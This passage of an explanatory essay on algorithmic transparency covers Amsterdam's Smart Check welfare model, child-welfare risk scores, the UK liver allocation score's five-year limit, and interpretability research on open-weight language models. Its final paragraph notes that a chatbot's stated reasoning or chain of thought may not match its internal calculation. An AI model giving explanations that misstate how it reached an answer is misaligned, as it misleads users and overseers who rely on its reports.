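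### The pilot and why the city stopped

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports found that the model, which the city had built to flag fewer applications than the old process, flagged more and was hardly better at picking out the right ones. The bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

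openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. A fair comparison was difficult because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced the old screening during the pilot. MIT Technology Review reports instead that staff reviewed the same applications alongside it. With so few applications, chance could also account for part of the 22% difference.

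Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while the old process flagged only about 7% of people. If the true shares were 50% in the training data and 7% among new applicants, and the features were otherwise equally informative, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of only about 9%. Raising the threshold would have solved that problem, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction, and evidently the readable curves didn't explain it either.

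In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The project team had wanted about another year of testing. The city went back to using caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the system, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It had expected the system to save €2.4 million a year.

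Openness did help outsiders check the city's conclusions. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes this as the first such arrangement that Lighthouse knows of. The journalists had to trust the city, which could have returned false totals, and staff couldn't exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results. But the tests let the journalists find the bias against parents, which they could not have found from the 15 curves.

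### What welfare recipients' representatives did with the features

In late 2021, Amsterdam showed Smart Check to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The project team presented the purpose, data, features and bias analysis, then answered questions. The council understood enough to object to particular features. It argued that treating year of birth as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory. The city then removed age and cut the number of features.

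The council still wanted the project to end. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, recalled that they had wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The city went ahead with the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about benefits.

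The council's objection did not come from misunderstanding the model, and a better explanation of the curves would not have answered it. The members understood the features well enough to improve the model, but they had no power to decide whether the city should build it. Elected councillors had even less influence at that stage, because the city told them about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

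Applicants could find Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms. Its entry, *Researchworthiness*, names broad types of data, such as assets, income and housing, but gives no curves or contributions. The entry also still states, as the city had hoped before the pilot, that the model judges applications better than staff and treats almost all groups more equally. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 and marked the system as out of use, but the entry doesn't give the pilot's results.

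The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* covers what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions generally. It reports that offering them a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of such systems. It recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design. Amsterdam involved such a group, which mainly advised the city to stop.

### Front-line officials and a score out of 20

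Amsterdam planned to train its staff to use Smart Check's explanations without relying on them too heavily, but the reports on the pilot focus on results rather than on how staff used the explanations. The best evidence about front-line officials comes from child welfare in the United States. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a risk score.

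Agencies have a reason to want such help. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with a similar score. It notes that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

The Colorado model is a linear regression with 460 possible features, fitted by a method that shrinks the less useful coefficients to zero. It predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. Caseworkers did not see the coefficients. Their screen showed a score from 1 to 20 and a chart of how often removal was predicted at each score, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. They looked at this screen only after discussing the report and reaching a first decision.

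Caseworkers accepted the score without question when it agreed with their decision, and they mostly ignored scores in the middle. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "I don't know what that means," although a chart on the same screen, which nobody discussed, explained it. When a high or low score contradicted them, caseworkers usually kept their decision and looked for faults in the model. They supposed, for example, that it gave too much weight to alcohol or to a family's history. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome, and no clear association between scores and decisions overall.

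The caseworkers correctly criticized the model for ignoring the current report, which meant that the score didn't reflect that a child had just been injured. But several were wrong to assume that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, because the model didn't use criminal records. All of them had attended a three-hour training session that covered which data the score used, though some admitted that they hadn't read the materials. A display of each feature's contribution, like Amsterdam's, might have corrected this mistake while they were using the score. Nobody tested such a display here, and the recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool.

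A score can influence officials more than it did in Colorado. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score along with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Timing may explain part of the difference from Colorado, where the teams had already decided when they saw the score. People in the apartment experiments who first made their own estimate were also better at resisting a wrong prediction, but a caseworker who resists a correct one may leave a child in danger.

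## The British liver allocation score and its published coefficients

British transplant doctors have less room to overrule a score than those caseworkers. They can turn down a liver the national system offers one of their patients, but they can't move a patient up the list. Since March 2018, the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked most adults on that list. It estimates how much longer each patient would live with the liver on offer than without a transplant.

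NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, has published the score's coefficients. The models are regressions, a kind doctors have used for decades. Even so, the score ranked patients with liver cancer too low for years, and it favours older patients over younger ones for a reason that can't be found by looking at any single coefficient.

NHS Blood and Transplant's launch slides, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, explain what changed in 2018. Until then, the local transplant centre had first claim on a liver and chose its sickest suitable patient. Now a computer scores every patient in the country whose blood group and weight suit the donor, and the highest scorer's hospital gets the offer. If the doctors there decline, the offer goes to the next patient's hospital. Emergency cases come first, and the score applies only to livers from brain-dead donors,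 not from donors whose hearts had stopped. The 2018 version used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

### From a coefficient to a chance of survival

The score combines a model of survival on the waiting list with a model of survival after a transplant. Each has one version for patients with liver cancer and another for everyone else, so there are four fitted models.

All four are Cox models, a standard tool for studying how long people live. The loan formula predicts whether something will happen, while a Cox model also predicts when. It works with the hazard, which is the rate at which people who are still alive die at a given moment. The developer estimates a baseline survival curve, the share of typical patients still alive after each day, and a coefficient for each feature:

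Patient's hazard = baseline hazard × e^(coefficient 1 × feature 1 + coefficient 2 × feature 2 + …)

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, lists hazard ratios, each of which is e to the power of a coefficient. In the post-transplant model for patients without cancer, the hazard ratio for being a hospital inpatient is 1.20, so the coefficient is the natural logarithm of 1.20, or 0.18. At any moment after the operation, an inpatient is 20% more likely to die or lose the new liver than an outpatient who is otherwise the same. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.41, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 41%.

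Raising the baseline survival rate to the power of a patient's hazard ratio gives that patient's chance of survival. If 85% of outpatients survive the first five years, the rate for inpatients, whose hazard ratio is 1.20, is 0.85^1.20, or 82%. Earlier abdominal surgery has a hazard ratio of 1.22, so an inpatient who has had it has a combined ratio of 1.20 × 1.22 = 1.46 and a 79% chance of survival.

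### Counting the years gained

A patient's expected survival is the area under the survival curve. A rough way to calculate it is to add up the share of similar patients alive in each year. Here is an invented patient:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 60% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 1.50 |
| With this liver | 95% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 86% | 4.51 |

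The benefit is 4.51 − 1.50 = 3.01 years, or about 1,100 days. The launch slides give example scores of 304, 690 and 764, which is consistent with a score measured in days.

The calculation stops after five years. To see what this does, suppose doctors knew exactly how long two patients would live:

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years without a transplant | 4 | 1 |
| Years with a transplant | 25 | 10 |
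| **True gain** | **21** | **9** |
| Years without, counting only the first five | 4 | 1 |
| Years with, counting only the first five | 5 | 5 |
| **Gain that the score counts** | **1** | **4** |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as many years from a transplant but ranks well below the older one. The score counts survival only up to a limit, which excludes 20 years of the younger patient's life after the transplant and five of the older patient's.

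The ranking would stay the same even if every coefficient in both models were exactly right, because the problem comes from the choice of what to predict, as it can with a lender's definition of default. The developers chose a five-year period because, in their words, "data were readily available" for that period and not for a longer one.

### What a reader of the tables would find

The effect of age is especially hard to work out from the published tables. The waiting-list model for patients without cancer has one term for age and another for age squared, because the risk doesn't change evenly over a lifetime. The 2021 paper gives their hazard ratios as 0.87 and 1.00. On its own, the 0.87 would mean that each extra year of age cuts the risk of dying by 13%, which is absurd. The squared term corrects this, but two decimals are too few to show by how much. Both 1.001 and 1.002 round to 1.00,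 yet a 60-year-old's risk would be about a quarter of a 30-year-old's at 1.001 and more than three times a 30-year-old's at 1.002.

Readers need to combine other entries to interpret them correctly. The hazard ratio for metabolic liver disease is 52 compared with alcohol-related disease, which on its own suggests a much higher risk. But the model also has a term for the combination of metabolic disease and bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails. At an average bilirubin level, the two terms together give a ratio of about 0.9, so the patient with metabolic disease is at slightly lower risk. NHS Blood and Transplant warns in the paper against reading such entries on their own.

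The paper also seems to contain a labelling error. It prints two versions of the updated waiting-list model, and in one of them the figures for bilirubin and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, appear to be swapped. In that version, doubling a patient's creatinine would multiply the risk of dying by 17, compared with about 1.9 in the other. A patient working out their own risk probably wouldn't suspect a mistake, though a transplant specialist would.

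The published coefficients contain some oddities. Inpatients on the waiting list have a hazard ratio of 0.55, so the model predicts that being in hospital nearly halves the risk of dying without a transplant, although the margin of error is wide. The benefit of a transplant is smaller if a patient is predicted to live longer without one or to die sooner after one. An inpatient therefore scores lower than an outpatient with identical test results.

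This resembles the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. Hospitals used to give livers to their sickest patients, so those patients left the list before they could die on it. The statisticians tried to correct for this by giving more weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list, but that may not have been enough. The practical harm looks small. In a simulation of the revised score, 52% of inpatients got a liver, compared with 46% of outpatients, presumably because inpatients have worse test results.

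### Why patients with liver cancer rarely came first

In 2020, NHS Blood and Transplant told its liver advisory group that the committee monitoring the scheme was worried about how few offers went to patients with liver cancer. The companion to the 2021 methods paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*, reports simulations based on 1,194 patients who were on the list in the scheme's first full year, 21% of whom had liver cancer. With the 2018 score, a cancer patient came first for 26 of 556 livers, or 5%. In practice, cancer patients received 12% of the livers.

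In March 2023 five clinicians and researchers reported in *The Lancet* that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Their paper, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), argued that patients and clinicians need to be able to understand the basis for allocation decisions.

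The tables don't make this obvious, because a hazard ratio compares patients only within one model. Someone could read every coefficient for cancer patients and for the others without learning which group the score predicts will die sooner. In the 2024 essay *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude that only running simulated patients through both models could reveal the problem. They suggest that the cancer patients in the training data may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

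The published figures suggest a more specific cause, which is how the models handled the year a patient joined the list. The original models included this year, so the developers had to assign new patients to one of the years in the data. They chose the earliest, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it. In the model for patients without cancer, 2006 had the highest hazard of the seven years, and the hazard for people who joined in 2009 was about a fifth as high. In the cancer model, 2009 had a fairly low hazard, and the hazard for people who joined in 2011 was 2.6 times as high. The models therefore treated new patients without cancer as if they had joined in an unusually high-risk year, while treating new cancer patients as if they had joined in a fairly low-risk one.

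The estimates for single years are imprecise, but the statisticians tested this explanation directly in one of the simulations by changing only the cancer patients' reference year in the 2018 score, from 2009 to 2011. The number of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first rose from 26 to 104. A statistician with the tables could have suspected the effect of the reference year much earlier, but only after finding out which year the computer used for new patients, which isn't one of the coefficients.

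*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), by surgeons and liver specialists from Leeds and London, replied to the letter that July. According to a reader's comment under the 2024 essay, it argues that cancer patients often have more stable livers and that early transplants can go badly for them because the cancer returns. These are good reasons for some cancer patients to wait, but they don't justify a ranking that depended so heavily on the choice of reference year.

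### How the age effect came to light

A patient group identified the age problem in 2015, three years before the launch. During the official consultation, it wrote that counting only five years underestimates what younger patients gain, and that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else. It could work this out from the five-year rule, without the coefficients. The advisory group approved the scheme in principle that May.

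People who joined the list later had less information. PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, a notice from a charity for people with a rare liver disease, told patients to expect a letter and named some of the features that count, such as age and blood test results. NHS Blood and Transplant's public web page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still describes the aim as increasing the life-years gained from transplanted livers. A reader would take that to mean all the years, and could not infer the five-year limit from a list of features.

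The *Financial Times* brought the issue to a wide audience in November 2023 by reporting the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

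She then found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison and his team. Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had also signed the *Lancet* letter. The calculator let her enter a patient's details and see the score, and she realised how much age mattered. The journalists in Rotterdam had tested the welfare model with invented people in much the same way.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that it was "impossible" for anyone under 45 to score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The simulations by NHS Blood and Transplant suggest that this goes too far. The table compares what happened in the scheme's first full year with what the revised score would have done if every liver had gone to the highest scorer:

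| Age | Patients on the list | Received a liver in practice | Would have received one under the revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 39 | 205 | 44% | 38% |
| 40 to 59 | 580 | 43% | 38% |
| 60 and over | 394 | 54% | 64% |

Younger adults still get livers in the simulation, but much less often than people over 60. People in their forties and fifties do no better than those under 40, so the disadvantage extends further up the age range than the newspaper's example suggests.

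Waiting times show a similar gap. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Before 2018 the difference was about 40 days, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*.

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) modelled how the score ranks people of different ages, using the blood tests of patients an Edinburgh transplant unit assessed over two decades. They report that the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients.

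### What the score achieved

The health service has a serious defence of the score, because fewer people die waiting for a liver. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) evaluated the scheme for NHS Blood and Transplant in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They found that in its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after a transplant did not worsen. Attia's group, which is critical of the score, also reports fewer early deaths on the list and death rates that became equal across ages. So some of the livers that younger patients missed out on went to older people who would have died sooner without them.

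The harder question is whether the five-year benefit calculation deserves the credit. Before the launch, statisticians compared several ways of ranking the patients of 2013:

| Ranking | Deaths on the list, or removals because of worsening illness | Total years lived by all patients |
|---|---|---|
| The old regional system | 93 | 4,581 |
| By need alone (shortest survival without a transplant) | 48 | 5,187 |
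| By benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking patients by need alone would have prevented as many deaths as the benefit score, which added only 1.4% to the years lived. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's expected survival over that period is about 4.5 years. The post-transplant model therefore hardly affects the ranking, which depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant. They suspect that the scheme saves lives because it measures need better, or because it gave patients in regions with too few livers access to livers from across the country.

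The post-transplant model is also weak at its intended task. The revised version scores 0.60 at ranking patients without cancer, where a random ranking would score 0.5.

A longer horizon would not necessarily put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who didn't, over more than five years. The gain was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those aged 70 and over. This method also has a cutoff, so it probably understates the youngest group's gain. But the gains vary far less than in the example of the two patients, and they suggest that the strongest case for change concerns people in their thirties and forties.

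It would also be difficult to estimate survival over 20 years. Most patients have had a transplant, died or left the list within two years, so there is little data on how long people live without a transplant after that. For the revised score, the statisticians had to construct the waiting-list curves from other published studies. Narayanan and colleagues propose collecting better data, or adjusting the ranking so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair. Removing age from the models would be easier to defend to the public, but they like that option least.

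### The 2022 revision and what patients can find now

NHS Blood and Transplant revised the score in 2022 to correct the bias against cancer patients. The version its working group recommended assigns new patients to the most recent years in the data and drops features that didn't clearly help the predictions, such as sex. In simulations of this version, cancer patients received 15% of transplants, compared with the actual 12%.

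That correction made the age effect worse. Cancer patients are older on average, and NHS Blood and Transplant acknowledged in the 2021 results that more livers would go to older people. It attributed this to treating cancer patients more fairly and did not mention the five-year limit as a cause.

The score remains in use. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force since October 2025, lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. It gives no coefficients and doesn't mention the five-year limit.

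A patient who looks for the formula through official channels is likely to end up at that policy. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, a transparency record published in June 2025, refers readers to it for a "detailed description of all models". The hazard ratios are in the advisory group's papers, but they aren't enough to calculate a score, because they are rounded and the baseline survival curves are shown only as graphs. By contrast, using SCHUFA's table of points requires only addition.

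The published coefficients helped a small group of clinicians and statisticians, and other people benefited once one of those specialists had built a calculator. Even the specialists took time, publishing the *Lancet* letter five years after the launch and the study of age six years after. The patient group had needed only a plain statement of the five-year rule, but the group had no power to change the design.

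According to the transparency record, patients can now question the information behind their ranking and ask for a person to review it, and NHS Blood and Transplant promises a reasoned answer to every challenge. It has also agreed to change a rule under pressure. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports its announcement on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts. Doctors and families had objected that children were waiting five times longer than adults. The old rule placed children behind adults in the queue for those hearts, so the families could see the problem without doing any calculations.

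## Language models with downloadable weights

Developers of some widely used language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, let anyone download every number in the fitted model. But there are billions of these numbers, and nobody can read them the way a transplant statistician reads the hazard ratios behind the liver score, which fit on a few pages.

A language model continues a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of calculations. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

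### What the download contains

Developers call a model "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights. The release usually consists of the weights, a description of the layers they belong to, the list of tokens, and code to run the model. Someone with a powerful enough computer can run the model privately, record what happens inside it, or train it further on new data.

Most releases leave out the training data, the training code, and records of the developer's choices. Outsiders usually can't find out which websites the developer filtered out, what it told the people who rated the model's answers, or which training runs it abandoned. The table of points from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, leaves out similar information.

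Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares 16 notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. None includes the training data recipe that the definition requires. The report estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, so this information is missing for some of the most capable models in use.

### Why a single weight has no meaning of its own

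Reading all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model at one per second, without stopping, would take about 2,200 years. The reader would still learn little, because a weight means something only in combination with others.

A tiny invented network shows why. It calculates what a bakery loses in a day from the number of loaves it bakes and the number customers want. Between the inputs and the output are two hidden units, nodes that add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total, or 0 if the total is negative:

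Unit 1 = max(0, 1 × baked − 1 × wanted)

Unit 2 = max(0, −1 × baked + 1 × wanted)

Loss in euros = 2 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 2

If the bakery bakes 50 loaves and customers want 40, unit 1 is 10, unit 2 is 0 and the loss is €20. If it bakes 40 and customers want 50, the loss is €30. Now swap the two units:

| Weight | Original network | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Baked to unit 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wanted to unit 1 | −1 | 1 |
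| Baked to unit 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Wanted to unit 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 1 to loss | 2 | 3 |
| Unit 2 to loss | 3 | 2 |

All six weights differ between the two networks, yet both networks give the same loss for any number of loaves. Unit 1 used to measure leftover bread and now measures the shortage. A layer of ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the output. The size of a weight can change too, because doubling both weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it leaves every output the same. In the loan formula, by contrast, the −0.8 always belongs to missed payments.

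A patient reader could still make sense of the bakery network, since each unit stands for one thing. In a language model, one unit usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, attribute this partly to superposition: a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over several of them. Two units, for example, have room for three concepts:

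| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The text is French | 1 | 0 |
| The text is about law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| The text is angry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each unit's activity by the concept's number for that unit and adds the results. A French text produces activities of 1 and 0, so the check for French gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. If the layer ignores negative results, only French remains. A French text about law produces the sum of the two rows, 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for French and law both give about 0.5. The signal is weaker but still correct, so the arrangement works as long as few concepts occur together. Someone who watched only unit 1 would see it respond to all three concepts and could not say what it stood for.

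### Dictionaries for internal activity

Researchers try to undo this mixing with a sparse dictionary, a long list of patterns of activity that they can label one by one. The usual method has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity of its units.
2. Train a second network to rebuild that activity by adding up entries from a much longer list, where each entry is a pattern across many units.
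3. Penalise the second network for using many entries at once, so that only a few are active at any point in the text.
4. Collect the passages where an entry is most active and label it accordingly.

The entries are patterns inside the network. Researchers call them "features", but "entries" is clearer because "feature" can also mean an input, such as income. In the example above, a dictionary with three entries could recover French, law and anger from the activity of two units.

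The AI company Anthropic built a dictionary of 30 million entries for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The entry is also active in some academic citations. In one, the model has to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The entry therefore contributes to the answer, and a label based only on sums would have missed part of what it does.

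The entries capture only part of a model's calculations. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller language model with 18 layers. They replaced the units that their largest dictionary was meant to imitate with the dictionary itself, then compared the most likely next token with the original model's. The two matched in about half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original model could predict very easily. Anthropic's team still uses such dictionaries, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, describes one common type as a valuable tool.

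### Tracing one answer step by step

A dictionary lists what is active but not what led to what. Anthropic's attribution graphs add the connections, for one prompt at a time:

1. Replace the units with dictionary entries, and add a correction for whatever the dictionary misses on this prompt, so that the output stays exactly the same.
2. Hold fixed the model's attention, the part of the network that moves information from one token to another.
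3. Multiply the strength of each active entry by its connection to each later entry. The result is its contribution to that later entry.
4. Keep only the most influential entries. This typically removes nine in ten of them and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
5. Group similar entries by hand and label the groups.
6. Change some entries in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

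Step 3 uses the same arithmetic as the loan formula. In an invented example, if an entry for Texas has a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to an entry for "say Austin", it contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to that entry. Unlike the loan formula's coefficients, which apply to everyone, the 0.4 holds only for this prompt.

The best-known graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, entries for Dallas activate entries for Texas, which combine with entries for "capital" to produce "Austin". There is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas entries with entries for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it was using the intermediate step.

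Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes show only a small fraction of what the model does. After step 4, a graph often still has hundreds of entries and tens of thousands of connections. The original method also did not explain why the model draws on one earlier token rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since extended the graphs to cover this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

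### Networks with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code using a method meant to make them easier to understand from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Then, for each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as many units as they could while the model could still do the task.

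One task was to close quoted text in Python, which allows single or double quotation marks but requires the closing mark to match the opening one. The researchers found that the model does this with only 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

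In another task, the model had to keep track of whether it was inside one pair of brackets or two. The researchers saw that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Advocates of open models hope for this kind of error-finding, and here specialists did it by reading a neural network.

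It is a success on a very small scale. The team interpreted only three of the 20 tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The few remaining nodes account for nearly everything the model does on these tasks, but there is no comparable figure for its behaviour overall. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models.

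OpenAI released the weights of its sparse models, so other researchers could examine them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They had a language model write a short rule for where each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

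| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Another sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on general text | 0.4% |

Pythia-70m has about a thousandth as many weights as a 70-billion-weight model. Even in a model this small, hardly any single weight has a short description that stays accurate when tested on new text. The test is also fairly lenient, because it covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

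### Reading unspoken words

The most prominent method from 2026 looks for words that a model could say but has not said. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), the method finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Researchers can then list the patterns active at any moment, which Anthropic calls the J-space.

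For example, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its pattern was active halfway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The list is short enough for anyone to read, but it leaves out most of what the network does. At any moment it contains a few dozen concepts, whose patterns make up under 10% of the activity inside the model. When Anthropic removed these patterns, the model almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

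It is unclear how much interpretability tools help someone judge whether an explanation is right. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested such tools for judging explanations of an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, and found that they gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first.

### Openness about how a model was built

None of these methods can recover the training data or the developer's reasons from the weights. A developer has to disclose those separately, and a few do:

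| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Study internal activity | Developer only | Anyone | Anyone |
| Search the training data | Developer only | Usually developer only | Anyone |
| Repeat the training | Developer only | Usually developer only | Anyone with enough computing power |

The OLMo models, from the US non-profit research institute AI2, are fully open. The Swiss model Apertus is also fully open, and Mozilla describes it as a public consortium's release of weights, data and training code. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre published it in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights.

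A computer can search trillions of tokens of training text, though nobody could read them all. A journalist could check whether a fully open model learned from a particular website, and a researcher could check whether the questions in a published test were in its training data. AI2 also offers users a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds passages in the training data that match parts of an answer word for word. A match can help a user check a quotation, though it doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. In Rotterdam, too, the training records showed that the welfare model had learned about young people from only 52 cases.

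*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies' openness on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover how the company built its main model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its distribution and use. Releasing the weights satisfies just one of the 100. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers collected the information for the other six.

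| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Neither xAI nor Midjourney shares any information about its training data, according to a summary by Stanford HAI. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the new edition set stricter standards for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Some companies also disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reports the computing power and energy it used for training.

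Companies that release their models' weights fall into two groups on the index. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential, average 30, well below the overall average. A company can publish every weight and still disclose less about how it built the model than some companies that publish none. Scores also reflect effort, because companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The index doesn't measure whether anyone outside the industry understands what companies disclose.

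Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, even if they release the weights. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template asks them to name their main datasets and, for text they collected from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. An author could learn from such a summary that a developer had copied a newspaper's site, but not whether it had used a particular article.

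### What a user gets to read

Most people who use a chatbot will never see its weights, an attribution graph or a summary of training content. They can ask the model why it gave an answer, and many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Both are post-hoc explanations or can work like them, because the text may not match the calculation inside the network.

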